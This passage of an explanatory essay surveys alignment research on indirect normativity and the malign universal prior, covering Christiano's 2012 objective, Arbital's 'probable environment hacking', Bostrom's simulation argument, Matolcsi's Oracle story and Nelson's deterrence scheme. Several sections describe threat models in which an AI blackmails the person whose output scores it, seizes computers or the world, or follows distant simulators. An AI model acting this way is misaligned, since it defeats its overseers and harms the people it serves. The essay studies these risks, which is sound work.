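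One reader compared the arrangement to a trade. The people in the computation care about our world but cannot act in it. The AI, which cares only about the computation, makes our world good for them, and in return they enter a high number.

Hypothetical people might prefer a different balance between their own interests and those of real people. Another reader asked what would happen if human values turned out to be largely selfish. The hypothetical Ana shares the real Ana's wish to flourish, but when she thinks "I", she means the Ana in the computation. She could ask the AI to look after her and neglect the real Ana, who volunteered. Christiano suspects that people who discovered they were hypothetical might change their minds about how much hypothetical people matter.

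Readers also doubted that anyone could manage the task. A prisoner who had to spend a century on one moral question might answer out of spite, and a person with unlimited computing power might entertain herself forever. Her values could drift while she was learning to build a stable society of copies. A programming mistake could also leave U without a value by starting an endless loop on T. The environment could stop any calculation that ran for more than, say, a million years, but Christiano ultimately wants its users to be able to run calculations of any length. One reader suggested keeping the time limit and giving T an instruction, possible only on a hypothetical computer, that reports whether a program will ever halt.

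### When the simplest model of Ana is a universe

All of this assumes that H is a model of Ana. Four months before publishing the objective, Christiano (2011) explained in *Hazards for formal specifications* why the shortest program might be something else. If the universe is deterministic and has a short description, the best specification of a person's behaviour will consist mainly of that description. The program simulates the whole universe and locates the person in it, so we learn nothing about her separately.

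It might also run a different universe, whose inhabitants simulate the person. If they have far more computing power than she does, they can predict what she will say. They can also alter her surroundings, and so control the results of the experiment without her noticing.

The following bit counts are invented, but they show how such programs could win:

| Program | Laws of the world | Finding and reading the output | Total |
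|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone model of Ana's brain | none | 1,000,000,000 (the brain itself) | 1,000,000,000 |
| Our universe plus an address | 16,000 | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| Simulators' universe plus an address | 17,000 | 2,980 | 19,980 |

The brain model is long because it has to list what Ana's genes and life have put into her brain. A deterministic universe produces all of that from its laws and starting state, so a program that simulates the universe needs only those and Ana's location. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* makes a similar comparison for a program that predicts what someone will type. It says the whole universe is probably simpler to simulate than Earth alone, because the universe has simpler initial conditions. But it also says that picking out the typing would likely be very complicated, so 4,000 bits may be much too low.

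The simulators' laws are longer than ours in this example, but the simulators can shorten the address by putting their copy of Ana's output somewhere easy to specify, such as beside the brightest object in their universe. Their program is 20 bits shorter than ours. If their address took 21 more bits, our program would be shorter by one bit. Nobody knows how to do the real count. Averaging over all the programs with the weights of the universal prior would not help much, since a lead of 20 bits gives the simulators' program about a million times the weight of ours. In either case, the brain model has almost no weight.

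Recording Ana for another year would not change the order, as long as all three programs reproduce that year correctly too. They differ only after the record ends and the first message from T appears on the screen.

The brain model reads the message and answers as Ana would. The program that simulates our universe may not read it. That program could match every output in the recording while ignoring its inputs, because the simulated universe contained the whole experiment, including the text on Ana's screen. After the record ends, such a program goes on printing whatever was typed at that keyboard in our history, possibly by someone other than Ana. The simulators' program reads the message and prints whatever number the simulators want. The AI then has a reason to do what they reward, and it might seize the computers after all.

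Authors could make it harder for a program to ignore its inputs by choosing Ana's questions with coin tosses. If the tosses are truly random, a program that ignores 1,000 of them has to store 1,000 bits to reproduce her answers. A program that feeds the inputs to the simulated screen does not have to store those bits, so it is shorter if the extra code takes fewer than 1,000 bits. This advantage depends on true randomness, because in a deterministic universe the laws already determine how the coins land. The tosses also do not stop the simulators, who can read the inputs and answer faithfully until the record ends.

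A program that simulates our universe and reads its inputs might work reasonably well. But it would put Ana in a simulated room on a simulated Earth, where she could fall ill, the power could fail, or someone else could use her keyboard. After a million years, the person entering the final number would probably not be Ana.

A common way to penalize programs for running time as well as length adds one bit each time the number of steps doubles, which is too little to matter here. If the universe takes 10¹²⁰ steps and the brain model 10²⁵, the penalty is about 400 bits for the universe and 83 for the brain model, while the original difference between the two programs is nearly a billion bits. A strict limit on steps would exclude the universe, but it would have to allow the brain model while ruling out every world that contains simulators. Christiano thought that other measures of complexity,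 or more specific models of computation, might remove particular hazards, but he did not see a general solution.

Christiano also considered agents that use timeless decision theory, which is related to updateless decision theory. Such an agent could realise that somebody is trying to specify its behaviour, and act differently to influence the result. Even a correct model would then describe someone who was performing for the modeller.

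### Whether the AI could influence its own judge

Wei Dai objected in 2012 that the AI might influence the hypothetical person to output a goal that is easy to achieve. It could do this if its decisions help determine what happens in computations that contain it. Dai thought this was a fairly strong argument against indirect normativity, whatever the person was supposed to output.

Another participant replied that the AI cannot control a program that takes no input from it. The people in the computation should accept no input from the AI and should not run it, just as they should not run any other dangerous AI. This reverses the usual problem of containing an AI, since the people are inside the computation and have to keep the AI out.

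This reply protects the people in the computation while they are still working out what they value. But they cannot keep the AI out forever, because the hospitals scored higher only if the hypothetical Ana might look at what the AI did. Christiano expected the people in the computation to simulate the AI eventually, and even to watch it reasoning about them before they chose the number. They would first need to learn enough to do this safely, because an AI that knows Ana is watching could, for example, threaten to harm people unless she enters 1. A participant in *an argument against indirect normativity*, who doubts that Christiano's approach is on the right track, points out that blackmail threatens any AI with this kind of decision theory, whatever its objective, unless the AI was designed to resist it. Nobody yet knows how to describe such a design.

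### Whether the AI could understand the formula

An AI can pursue U without running H and T, because it can reason about the result. Christiano argued that an AI that reasons as well as we do would know to avoid whatever we expect to be bad according to U, such as torture.

A critic tested this argument by replacing the brain data in the formula with a cryptographic hash, a scrambled fingerprint from which nobody can feasibly recover the original. H then begins with a brute-force search for the data that match the hash. The value of U stays the same, and we can still be fairly sure that torture is bad according to U. But the AI cannot learn this from the formula alone unless it can break the hash. The critic thought that the original data might be nearly as hard as the hash for an AI to understand with the computing power it would have at first.

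Christiano answered that the AI could notice that humans are good at predicting other humans, and then use their models or ask them. The critic wondered what it would ask, since nobody has formally defined "torture" for it. To use people's answers as evidence about U, the AI also has to infer from its observations that the long string in its code is a recording of a woman who lived nearby. Christiano had doubts about this step, partly because an AI that reasons with the universal prior might conclude that it is in a simulation and interpret its observations very differently.

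An AI that does not yet understand U may still want resources to learn more about it. Readers worried that it would use up the Earth on the calculation before it learned that the hypothetical people would object. One of them thought an AI clever enough to see why it should take over the world would probably also see that it should do so without destroying the world, and was more worried that the AI would never manage to do anything.

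In a later discussion, Christiano agreed that no known technique could build an AI with such an abstract objective. He still thought people can try to maximise the result of a long process of reflection they could never simulate, at least by doing useful things such as gathering resources. His opponent replied that people are good at only some special goals of this kind, because their intuitions about mathematics come from statements with short proofs. Christiano considered the approach at best a fallback if methods with more direct feedback failed.

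### Why the 2021 definition uses people in the real world

Christiano returned to indirect normativity in a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, the problem of getting an AI to tell us what it knows. He later explained why he defined utility differently there than in 2012. His main concern was that an AI could gain power without being able to reason about the 2012 formula. To a lesser extent, he worried that hypothetical people in such a strange situation might reach bad conclusions, or at least different ones from ours.

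The newer definition uses questions that a capable AI should find easier. Ana might say today that she trusts the judgement she will have next week, if the AI keeps her safe until then. Next week's Ana can choose a later version of herself, and so on, and these versions of Ana say what they want their future to look like. To answer for them, the AI has to predict how ordinary people will behave and how its own actions will affect the world. Any AI that seeks power needs to make predictions about the world anyway.

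A questioner pointed out that the chain might still end with an Ana who lives in a future so unlikely that the AI has no need to predict it well. Christiano hopes to avoid this by using people who are very similar to, and ideally indistinguishable from, those who will really exist. The questioner also asked how a busy woman in the future would come to give advice about the present. Christiano would ask her only what she wants next. If the AI could not provide it, that would count against the earlier choices that led to her situation.

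Christiano concedes that the strong form of this idea probably fails. A wiser Ana might realise that the AI had done something wrong years before. If she said so, the AI would choose a different future and she would never exist, so she has a reason to say that she is happy.

The new definition also no longer uses the record to identify Ana. It relies on the AI's answers being about the real woman, so it first requires a method for getting such answers from whatever model of the world the AI has learned. The 2012 objective was supposed to identify her from the string of recorded data without any such method, but the shortest program that reproduced the string could still describe someone else.

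## An AI that cares about whoever is typing, and the simulations that could mislead it

If Ana is sitting at the AI's keyboard, the authors could leave out the record of her behaviour and tell the AI to serve whoever is typing. Such an objective is indexical, like Kaplan's rule for "I". It scores a history h together with x, the place in h where the AI receives its keystrokes:

U(h, x) = g(C(h, x), h)

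C returns the people who cause the keystrokes that arrive at x, and g scores how well h goes for them. The authors still have to define "people" and "cause", but they don't need to describe Ana or store anything about her. Duplicates of Ana and the AI aren't a problem either, because each copy of the AI serves the Ana at its own keyboard.

However, the AI has to work out h and x from its inputs, and many pairs could fit those inputs. If the AI assigns most of the probability to pairs in which somebody else causes the keystrokes, it will serve somebody else.

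Arbital's *Distant superintelligences can coerce the most probable environment of your AI* (2016) explains how a distant agent could bring this about. Arbital calls the method "probable environment hacking". It has five steps:

1. Somewhere far away there is a superintelligence, an agent much more capable than any human, that would like to influence what happens here.
2. It runs a large number of AIs that receive the same inputs as ours and have no way to tell that they are not ours.
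3. Our AI works out that such an agent probably exists and what it is likely to do.
4. Our AI considers itself equally likely to be any of these AIs, so it concludes that it is almost certainly in a simulation and that the simulator causes its keystrokes.
5. It acts on what it now believes about its surroundings, and the simulator can choose those facts, including what the apparent programmers want.

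Our AI does all this on the computer in front of Ana, although nobody has tampered with it and no signal has reached it from the superintelligence. Arbital notes that the harm comes from our AI's own model of the distant agent. That agent has a reason to run the copies only if it uses what Arbital calls a logical decision theory, such as the updateless decision theory in Christiano's 2012 proposal. An agent using such a theory chooses as though its choice also determined what our AI predicts it will do. The distant agent would prefer that our AI expected the copies but that the agent never had to run them. Running them could still be worthwhile, because simulating an AI takes few resources compared with everything the AI's civilisation might one day control.

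According to Arbital, the attack would work by default under three conditions:

- The AI uses "naturalized induction" or something similar, which means that it treats itself as part of the world and reasons about what causes its inputs.
- It thinks that distant superintelligences probably use a logical decision theory and care about what happens in our part of the universe.
- Its goals depend on its beliefs about its surroundings, so that changing those beliefs changes what it tries to do.

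An objective about whoever is typing meets the last condition by design. It also nearly requires the first, because an AI that never reasons about the causes of its inputs can't find a typist. Arbital suggests adding a check that depends directly on an input, such as a switch. A distant simulator can't stop Ana from pressing a switch in our world.

How badly things go for Ana depends partly on what the simulations contain. If each one has a person at the keyboard, the AI may treat her much as it treats Ana. She would be as real as Ana if Chalmers is right. A simulation could use less computation by leaving out the person and generating the keystrokes directly, and "whoever is typing" would then mean the simulator. Harris, in *The simulation argument reconsidered*, sees no obvious reason why the inhabitants of a simulation could not create simulations of their own. In that case, the typist,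 her simulator and the simulator's simulator would all have helped to cause the keystrokes, and the phrase could refer to any of them.

### Bostrom's argument about simulated people

The idea that copies could outnumber originals is best known from an argument about people. Bostrom (2003), in *Are you living in a computer simulation?*, assumes that a computer would have conscious experiences if it simulated a brain in enough detail. He estimates that simulating the entire mental history of humankind would take between 10³³ and 10³⁶ operations. A computer with the mass of a large planet could perform about 10⁴² operations per second, so it could simulate that history in one second with a millionth of its capacity.

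The fraction of all people with experiences like ours who live in simulations is then:

f_sim = (f_P × f_I × N) / (f_P × f_I × N + 1)

Here f_P is the fraction of civilisations at our level that survive until they can run such simulations, a stage Bostrom calls posthuman. Of those, a fraction f_I are interested in simulating their ancestors, and each interested civilisation runs N simulations on average.

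Suppose N is a million. If one civilisation in a hundred survives and one in a hundred of the survivors is interested, f_sim is 100/101, or 99%. For most people to live outside simulations, f_P × f_I would have to be less than one in a million. Bostrom expects N to be extremely large, so he concludes that at least one of three things is true:

- f_P is close to 0, so almost no civilisations like ours reach the posthuman stage.
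- f_I is close to 0, so almost none of those that reach it want to run many simulations of their ancestors.
- f_sim is close to 1, so almost everyone with experiences like ours lives in a simulation.

He does not claim to know which, and suggests dividing one's belief roughly evenly among the three. The philosopher Teruji Thomas has since argued directly that he himself is much more likely to be in a simulation than not.

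Bostrom uses a "bland indifference principle" to get from f_sim to a belief about oneself. If a fraction x of people with experiences like yours live in simulations, and you have no evidence about whether you are one of them, you should believe with probability x that you are. He compares this to a stretch of DNA with no noticeable effects. If 30% of people have it and you haven't been tested, you should think there is a 30% chance that you have it.

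*A Patch for the Simulation Argument* (Bostrom and Kulczycki, 2011) corrects a mistake in the formula. The formula assumes that civilisations that run simulations had about as many people in their early history as those that don't. Suppose one civilisation of 100 billion people dies out, and another has only a billion people before it runs ten simulations of its past. The formula gives f_sim as 83%, but only 10 billion of the 111 billion people, or 9%, are in simulations. The argument still works if such differences are not astronomically large. It can also be repaired by counting only people at our stage of history, for example those born at a certain distance in time from the first one-megahertz processor.

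An AI can narrow the count further by including only the AIs with its exact inputs. Bostrom's simulators are interested in their ancestors in general, and he sees little reason to think you are in a simulation of a single mind. Most simulated people would be in such simulations only if these were about 100 billion times as numerous as simulations of everyone. But if an AI is about to make a decision that affects a whole civilisation, simulators who want to influence that decision have a reason to simulate that one mind many times.

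### The Oracle and the alien treaty

Matolcsi (2024), in *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case of a simpler argument*, tells a story about an AI in this position. Humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligence that honestly tries to predict what people will observe. An alien civilisation demands territory. The humans ask the Oracle how likely their President is to approve, ten years later, of how they handled the crisis, first if they go to war and then if they give in.

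By any normal calculation the humans would win the war, and the demands are unjust and would require great sacrifices. But the Oracle reasons that simulators could use few resources to create millions of small worlds, each containing only an Oracle and its observations, to influence civilisations that rely on real Oracles. It concludes that it is probably in one of these worlds. It also estimates that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than human values are, so the simulators probably favour the aliens. They would show it a President who approves if it recommended the treaty and one who disapproves if it recommended war. The Oracle therefore predicts that the President will approve of the treaty, and the humans sign it.

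In this story, the simulators influence only the prediction. The question keeps its meaning because "the President approves" always refers to the same observation. An objective about whoever is typing could fail the same way. Even if the AI knew that a woman was at the keyboard, it might expect a simulator to reward her for something that would be disastrous for the real Ana.

Matolcsi gives two explanations of what went wrong. One is that the Oracle and the humans have different evidence about whether they are in a simulation. A farmer whose planet the aliens take over asks why anyone would simulate his life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle replies that this would be a good point if he existed outside the one sentence it has heard from him.

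Suppose there is one original world, one complete simulation with farmers in it, and 998 small worlds that contain only an Oracle. If all of them have equal weight, the Oracle should give itself a 0.1% chance of being in the original world. A farmer should say 50%, because the small worlds contain no farmers. Both estimates are correct, but the farmer bears the consequences of a decision based on the Oracle's.

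The humans could require the Oracle to assume that they exist, which would rule out the small worlds. Matolcsi thinks this would not be enough, because simulating everyone on Earth would still take few resources compared with the influence it could give over the future of a universe. If 998 complete simulations replaced the small worlds, the farmer's chance of being in the original would also fall to 0.1%, so he and the Oracle would agree. Matolcsi grants that people who thought they were probably in a simulation might even want to please the simulators. But the original humans would still lose their territory.

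The explanation he considers more important is that the humans asked for probabilities when they needed expected values. In the original world, large parts of the universe depend on where the border is. In a simulation, the decision affects only the resources that the simulators have set aside for it. Suppose there are a million indistinguishable simulations, and the decision matters a trillion times more in the original:

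| Where the decision happens | Probability | Value of refusing the treaty | Probability × value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original world | about 1 in a million | +1,000,000,000,000 | about +1,000,000 |
| One of the simulations | almost 1 | −1 | about −1 |

Refusing is clearly better, even though the Oracle is almost certainly in a simulation. The simulators would need more than a trillion copies to make refusing the worse choice. That may be feasible, since at Bostrom's higher estimate one planet-sized computer could run a trillion complete human histories in about twelve days.

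But running the copies takes resources. If what is at stake in a simulation is roughly the resources the simulators put into it, then the total at stake in all the copies is roughly the total they put in. Simulators who want a net gain will put in less than they hope to get from the original world, so the original should still matter more than all the copies together.

Matolcsi applies the same reasoning to himself. He thinks there is a decent chance he will see a message of thanks in the sky when he finishes writing, shortly before the simulators shut him down. He would still refuse a $100 bet that he will see it, because the winnings would be worthless to him if he won.

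This reply depends on what the AI values. Matolcsi has in mind a utilitarian who cares a trillion times more about a trillion times as many lives. An objective that scores how well things go for one typist, on a scale from 0 to 1, cannot produce such a ratio. Helping the real Ana might raise the score by 0.8 in the original world and lower it by 0.8 in each simulation, so the effects in the million simulations would determine what the AI does. The authors could remove the upper limit, but a simulator could then promise enormous rewards to the simulated typist.

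Matolcsi admits that some simulations could be very large, or that the simulators could reward people in their own, larger universe, but in his reply to the problem he treats this as a small correction. Two months earlier, in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, he had thought that most of the expected value might come from such rewards, because a billionth of a universe a trillion times the size of ours would be worth a thousand of ours.

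Counting copies also makes no sense if there are infinitely many of them. Matolcsi regards the better-known argument about the universal prior, which weights observers by the length of their descriptions, as a special case of his own. He also says that none of this will probably matter in practice for some time, because a truthful Oracle is hard to build for more ordinary reasons.

### Would experience correct the belief?

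Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed the problem in the comments on the Arbital page. Christiano distinguishes an AI that makes a few mistakes because of its beliefs about simulations from one that is, say, 99.999% sure it is in a simulation. If the AI makes only a few mistakes and people correct them, the damage is limited. That is still a demanding requirement, because every prediction system could make the same mistake at once and keep making it until a human steps in.

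An AI that was 99.999% sure it was in a simulation could make tens of thousands of mistakes. Christiano calls this a failure of learning, because by the hundredth time the AI expects a simulator to intervene and nothing happens, it should have learned the general principle that it is not in a simulation. He thinks that giving equal weight to every observer is a critical learning failure, and that calling beliefs about being in a simulation "true" or "false" assumes too much philosophically. AIXI avoids the extreme form of this problem because its hypotheses include simple predictors that reject the simulation argument.

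In a favourable case, the AI could learn quickly. Suppose it starts out 99.999% sure that it is in a simulation, and expects its simulator to reveal itself at half of all important decisions. After 17 such decisions with no sign of a simulator, the AI's probability that it is in a simulation has fallen to about 43%.

Yudkowsky questions whether the AI's belief "I am probably a copy" is an error. Simulating an AI at an early stage takes very little compute. If our AI can predict distant superintelligences well enough to detect a bluff, they have a reason to actually run millions of copies. The belief would then be true of almost every AI that holds it, so a safeguard that removes only false beliefs would not remove it.

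A simulator could also create new copies that remember all 17 uneventful decisions. Our AI's memories would fit these copies as well as they fit the original. If the AI gives the original and each copy equal weight, it would again be right to think at the eighteenth decision that it is probably a copy, even though the same reasoning has been wrong in our world 17 times in a row.

Much therefore depends on how the AI generalises. If it learns whatever rule has worked best in its own history, it will stop expecting simulators, which is good for people in our world, but if it starts by counting observers, it can explain away that whole history. Even an AI that learns well could make its first mistake in an irreversible decision, such as signing away a planet. Correction by experience therefore works much better for an AI that makes many small decisions than for one that makes a single large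 one.

Arbital's main recommendation is that an AI with limited autonomy should not think about distant superintelligences at all. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences* acknowledges that this would keep the AI from considering questions that would naturally occur to it, such as why we have not seen any aliens. Christiano thinks it is futile to keep a sophisticated AI from considering scenarios that humans can imagine, and he is more optimistic about straightforward ways to prevent the problem. He also worries that researchers who raise concerns this strange will have trouble getting people to listen to more solid ones. Yudkowsky agrees that he would not raise this concern first. But he thinks it matters if designers give an AI great computing power and goals that need only a fraction of that power, because the AI could use the rest to think hard about a hostile superintelligence.

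### Using the same uncertainty to restrain an AI

The idea of manipulating an AI with simulations seems to have started as a way to protect people. Rolf Nelson proposed it on a mailing list in 2007. Suppose people worry that they will accidentally build a rogue AI. They could promise that, if they build a friendly AI instead, they will have it simulate the rogue AI and reward the simulated AI for treating people well. A real rogue AI that knows of the promise can't be sure it isn't in the simulation.

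The philosopher Adam Elga had already described a human version in 2004, as Nelson notes in *Adam Elga on deterrence* (2007). Dr. Evil learns that captors hold a duplicate of him and will torture it unless it surrenders, and he can't tell which of the two he is. Elga concluded that Dr. Evil should surrender, but was not entirely comfortable with this.

Nelson gives an example using a version of AIXI. A coin toss decides whether Alice or Bob will build an AI. Alice would succeed in building a friendly one, while Bob would build the AIXI variant by mistake. Alice announces in advance that, if she wins, her AI will simulate Bob's and cut off its reward unless it leaves people reasonable freedom. Bob's AI can expect a reward of 1 if it takes over the real world ruthlessly and 0.999 if it takes over but leaves people their freedom. If it assigns probability p to being in Alice's simulation, ruthlessness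 has an expected reward of 1 − p and restraint has one of 0.999, so it prefers restraint when p exceeds 0.001. Under the universal prior, this can hold even if the program that places the AI in the simulation is almost ten bits longer than the one that places it in Bob's world.

In Matolcsi's version, if humanity builds a safe superintelligence, humanity's descendants simulate many societies that are about to build AI. If an AI takes over in one of these simulations and then changes its own code so that it will leave humans alone for at least a billion years, the simulators give it ten planets in the real universe. An AI that harms people gets at most a server to run on. An AI that wants as many paperclips as possible loses one planet by sparing Earth if its world is real, and gains ten if it is in such a simulation. It should spare Earth if it thinks the chance of being in one is above 1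 in 11.

The expected-value reply that could have saved the Oracle's owners does not protect the paperclip maximiser from this offer. The maximiser still values the real universe far more than a simulated one, but it has to give up only one planet. By the same reasoning, a distant simulator might do better to ask Ana's AI for something small than for control of the Earth.

Nate Soares, whose earlier arguments Matolcsi was answering, replies that the number of simulations is irrelevant. An AI that maximises expected paperclips would consider how much the worlds where humanity succeeds can offer it, and those worlds may be too rare to offer enough. If humanity could have succeeded only if 75 even-odds quantum events had gone differently, those worlds have about 2⁻⁷⁵ of the weight of the worlds where it failed. All 10²² or so stars in their visible universe would then be worth less than one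 star here to the AI. Matolcsi does not believe that the chance is so small, and he would count help from any sufficiently similar civilisation, including one whose history separated from ours long ago. Soares agrees that changing 75 events would very likely be enough if the changes could start fifty years ago. But he thinks that such distant civilisations would have far too many doomed worlds to rescue, and that rival AIs would make offers of their own.

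Matolcsi concedes that, for an AI of this kind, one simulation with a reward of ten million planets would have the same effect as a million simulations with rewards of ten planets each. He would still run many, because a real AI might reason less consistently and give more weight to how likely it is to be in a simulation.

Another critic points out that an AI that has taken over could also run simulations, in which nobody rewards restraint. If humanity had little chance of winning, such AIs would have far more resources to run them than humanity's descendants. Matolcsi answers that simulations take few resources to run and that the rewards are what matter. Some humans would give many planets to save one Earth, whereas an AI whose only goal is making paperclips has no reason to offer more.

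It is also unclear whether anyone would keep the promise. A commenter compares it to a child's vow to spend all his future money on comic books, a vow he will ignore as an adult. Matolcsi replies that the adult might well keep a vow to spend a hundred-millionth of it. Nelson lists the same problem in *Things that could go wrong (version 2)* (2012). He adds that the AI might treat the offer as coercion and ignore it on principle, or that other simulation arguments might outweigh this one. He had written in 2007 that the plan would probably fail but might be worth trying, given the stakes. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* tells such an AI that it is probably in a simulation that tests its benevolence and has an unknown number of levels.

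Ana might be able to use one of the failures on Nelson's 2007 list, which is that simulations can't deter an AI whose goals refer explicitly to things outside any simulation. An objective about whoever is typing could therefore set U to 0 whenever x is inside a simulation. The AI would then choose as though it were the original, however many copies there were, because nothing it did in a simulation would affect its score.

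To do this, the authors need a mathematical definition of "simulation" that works for every candidate physics. It must cover only the parts of a history that some agent within that history is computing. It can't cover every history that a program computes, because that would include all the histories on a list of world-programs. If our own world turns out to be a part that such an agent is computing, the AI will have no reason to help Ana rather than ignore her.

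## The argument that simulated civilisations could steer the universal prior

An AI that gives every copy of itself the same weight can be misled by whoever makes the most copies. An AI that uses the universal prior gives shorter hypotheses more weight, so a million copies do not automatically outweigh one original. In a 2016 blog post, *What does the universal prior actually look like?*, Christiano argued that simulators could still gain control of such an AI's predictions. He suspected that the prior is malign, meaning that much of the weight behind important predictions belongs to agents who want to influence whoever uses it. Matolcsi thinks the same worry arises without the universal prior. But authors who can't name the right physics may put the prior into their objective, and then the length of the simulators' programs affects what the objective refers to.

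### From a short program to a false prediction

Suppose a camera in Ana's room records a long string of bits, and people use the universal prior to predict the next ones before they make an important decision. Christiano's argument then has six steps:

1. Some very short programs compute large universes with simple laws. Christiano expects that a Turing machine with two to four internal states is enough for a physics that can support life.
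2. Life evolves in some of these universes, and agents with goals spread until they control most of the space.
3. The agents discover that their laws are simple. They realise that programs which compute their universe have a large weight in the universal prior, and some of them want to influence events in other worlds.
4. A program that computes their universe also needs a rule for what to print, such as the state of one cell at regular intervals. The agents work out which rules are shortest and take control of the places these rules read. Christiano calls such a place an output channel.
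5. They study other universes to find people who use the universal prior for important decisions, and work out what data those people will have. They write one of these strings of data to their channels. If it is the string from Ana's camera, the programs that read the channels predict her camera correctly and keep their weight while other programs fail.
6. When the important decision comes, the agents write whatever bits will make it go their way.

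Even if just one civilisation in 1,000 tries this, the weight of the whole scheme falls by a factor of only 1,000, which is about the same as adding 10 bits to a program.

The simulators' program needs no extra instruction to print a million correct predictions and then a deceptive one. It consists of the laws, the starting state and the rule for printing, which are the same whether or not the inhabitants are honest. The program computes their decision to deceive as part of their history. A programmer who wanted the same behaviour without simulating anyone would have to add an instruction to change the output at step 1,000,000, and the number alone could take 20 bits.

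*The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) illustrates how a shortest program can work indirectly. Its example is a version of the programming language Python in which programmers must type every letter of code ten times, except for text in quotation marks. Python's exec command runs quoted text as code, so a program of 1,000 letters would take 10,000 letters written out in full but only 1,040 with exec. Nearly all of the shortest programs in this language would therefore use exec, and they would lose any security that the new language had and ordinary Python lacked. Similarly, the shortest program for Ana's camera might work by simulating somebody else's universe.

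### A civilisation in sixteen bytes

Xu also estimates how long the simulators' program would be, using Conway's Game of Life as the physics. The Game of Life is a grid of cells that are either on or off. Each cell's next state depends only on its current state and how many of its eight neighbours are on.

| Item | Estimate | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of the Game of Life | 4 bytes | a real 6-byte program, which a friend of Xu's thinks contains about 4 bytes of information |
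| Starting pattern that leads to intelligent life | 8 bytes | a guess that some pattern in an 8 × 8 square is enough |
| Rule for reading a cell | 2 bytes | a guess |
| Whole program | "maybe 16 bytes" | a rough total (the three items add up to 14) |
| Plausible range | 10 to 1,000 bytes | a guess |
| Information in the observations before an important decision | at least 1,000,000 bytes | a guess |

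Only the first item starts from something people have built, and even for that item Xu chose the shortest of several programs. The others are 32, 39 and 96 bytes long. Xu justifies this choice by saying that simulators can concentrate on users whose universal machine happens to give the simulators' universe a short program.

The starting pattern is much more doubtful. A pattern of 10 cells can grow forever in the Game of Life, and a pattern of 12 cells copies itself in a variant called HighLife. But growing and copying are much simpler than intelligence, and nobody has shown that any pattern in an 8 × 8 square leads to intelligence.

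The observations before the decision indicate that someone is using the universal prior, on a particular machine, for something important. Xu estimates that any program that fits these observations must be at least a million bytes long. This figure is meant to show how much room the simulators have. A civilisation would take up at most 1,000 of those bytes, and the rest could describe a universe whose inhabitants care about this decision.

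However, a program can be far shorter than the data it produces. Hutter guessed that the laws of physics take about 16,000 bits. If the universe is deterministic and an address takes another 4,000 bits, a program of 20,000 bits (2,500 bytes) could produce everything Ana's camera ever records. A civilisation of 1,000 bytes would no longer be negligible compared with that. The simulators' influence depends on how much longer or shorter their shortest program is than the honest one, which we cannot determine from Xu's estimate.

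### The anthropic update and Cohen's objections

The honest program for Ana's camera computes our universe, then finds one small chip on a moving planet and translates its electrical states into bits. The simulators can write their output somewhere much easier for a program to read. But they also have to pick the data from Ana's camera out of a great many strings they could write, and that might seem to take as many bits as the honest program needs.

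Christiano replies that simulators have no reason to write strings that affect nothing they care about. Suppose, for illustration, that there are 2²⁰⁰ cameras and other sources of data, and 2¹⁶⁰ of them supply someone who uses the universal prior for an important decision. A program that picks one source by number needs a 200-bit index. Simulators who choose at random from the important sources pick Ana's camera with probability 2⁻¹⁶⁰, which is equivalent to a 160-bit index. This 40-bit reduction multiplies the simulators' weight by about a trillion.

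This saving is called the anthropic update. Xu guesses that between one universe in a million and one in a billion uses a machine that favours a given civilisation, which would save 20 to 30 bits. If one decision in a thousand is important, that saves another 10 bits. The simulators have the advantage if these savings, together with their easier output channel, exceed the bits needed to specify their universe and to get a civilisation in it to try to steer the prior.

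The AI safety researcher Michael Cohen disputed the argument in a detailed exchange with Christiano. One of his objections is that the inhabitants of a program can't see what it prints. For every program that prints a 1 in some situation, another of equal length prints a 0 in the same situation, so the inhabitants can't work out from what they observe what effect they are having.

Christiano answers that wrong guesses do not harm the plan. Suppose the inhabitants encode the data from Ana's camera in a beam of energetic photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A program that reads the frequencies backwards gets the first bit wrong and loses all its weight. Any program that reads the beam and still matches the camera must be reading it correctly, so it will also output the false bit at the end as the inhabitants intended. The inhabitants can use many channels at once, for example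 by arranging clumps of matter the size of stars or building a quadrillion cameras.

Cohen also doubts that sensible agents would gamble on such guesses. Christiano had said that a civilisation could use fewer resources on average by attempting the plan with a probability of only 1%. Cohen compares this to taking a 1% chance of buying a $100 pair of shoes, which lowers the expected price to $1 but probably leaves you without the shoes. Christiano replies that influence over a prediction doesn't shrink in proportion. If the simulators outweigh the honest program by 1,000 to 1, they have 99.9% of the probability. Acting half as often leaves them with 99.8%, and acting one time in a hundred leaves them with 91%.

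Cohen's strongest objection is that a program could make the anthropic update without any civilisation. It could search possible worlds for data that matter to decision-makers and print those data honestly. He gave rough estimates of what each route would take:

| What has to happen | Best guess | Range |
|---|---|---|
| A civilisation with goals emerges | 18 bits | 10–50 |
| The program has not printed anything yet | 18 bits | 10–30 |
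| The civilisation guesses correctly how to control the output | 40 bits | 18–150 |
| It decides to write the important strings | 15 bits | 8–35 |
| It decides to deceive | 5 bits | 1–12 |
| **Total with a civilisation** | **96 bits** | |
| **Direct program without one** | **30 bits** | 18–100 |

The 5 bits for deception mean that 31 out of 32 civilisations that try to control the output would aim only for accuracy, because they think their world will end if the program makes a mistake. On these figures, the direct program is 66 bits shorter and has about 7 × 10¹⁹ times the weight, so the predictions would not be deceptive. Cohen later lowered the 40 bits to 25, which still leaves a gap of 51 bits.

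Christiano replied that the simulators could benefit from the same kind of search. A program could scan possible worlds for patterns that civilisations had left to be found, and he thinks such patterns are easier to define than "data that matter to a decision-maker". Cohen agreed that this would save many bits and thought the two definitions were probably within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The figure of 15 plus 5 bits also implies that only one civilisation in a million would try, which Christiano found surprising but not indefensible. By then they disagreed mainly about which definition is shorter, and nobody has written out either one. A 15-bit advantage would give the simulators more than 30,000 times the weight of the honest program.

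### The same planet in two universes

Wei Dai compared the two kinds of program part by part in a reply to Cole Wyeth, who had been sceptical of Christiano's argument. Wyeth (2025) quotes the reply in *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* and calls the two universes Predictoria and Adversaria. People in Predictoria use the universal prior to make predictions, and a civilisation in Adversaria wants to influence them. Dai imagines this civilisation running a trillion simulations of their planet. For simplicity, he treats the simulations as full-size physical replicas with hidden machines that can alter crucial events.

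Dai also assumes that both universes are deterministic and have the same laws, P, but perhaps different starting conditions. The shortest programs then have these lengths:

real planet: K(P) + K(start of Predictoria | P) + K(pointer to the planet | …)

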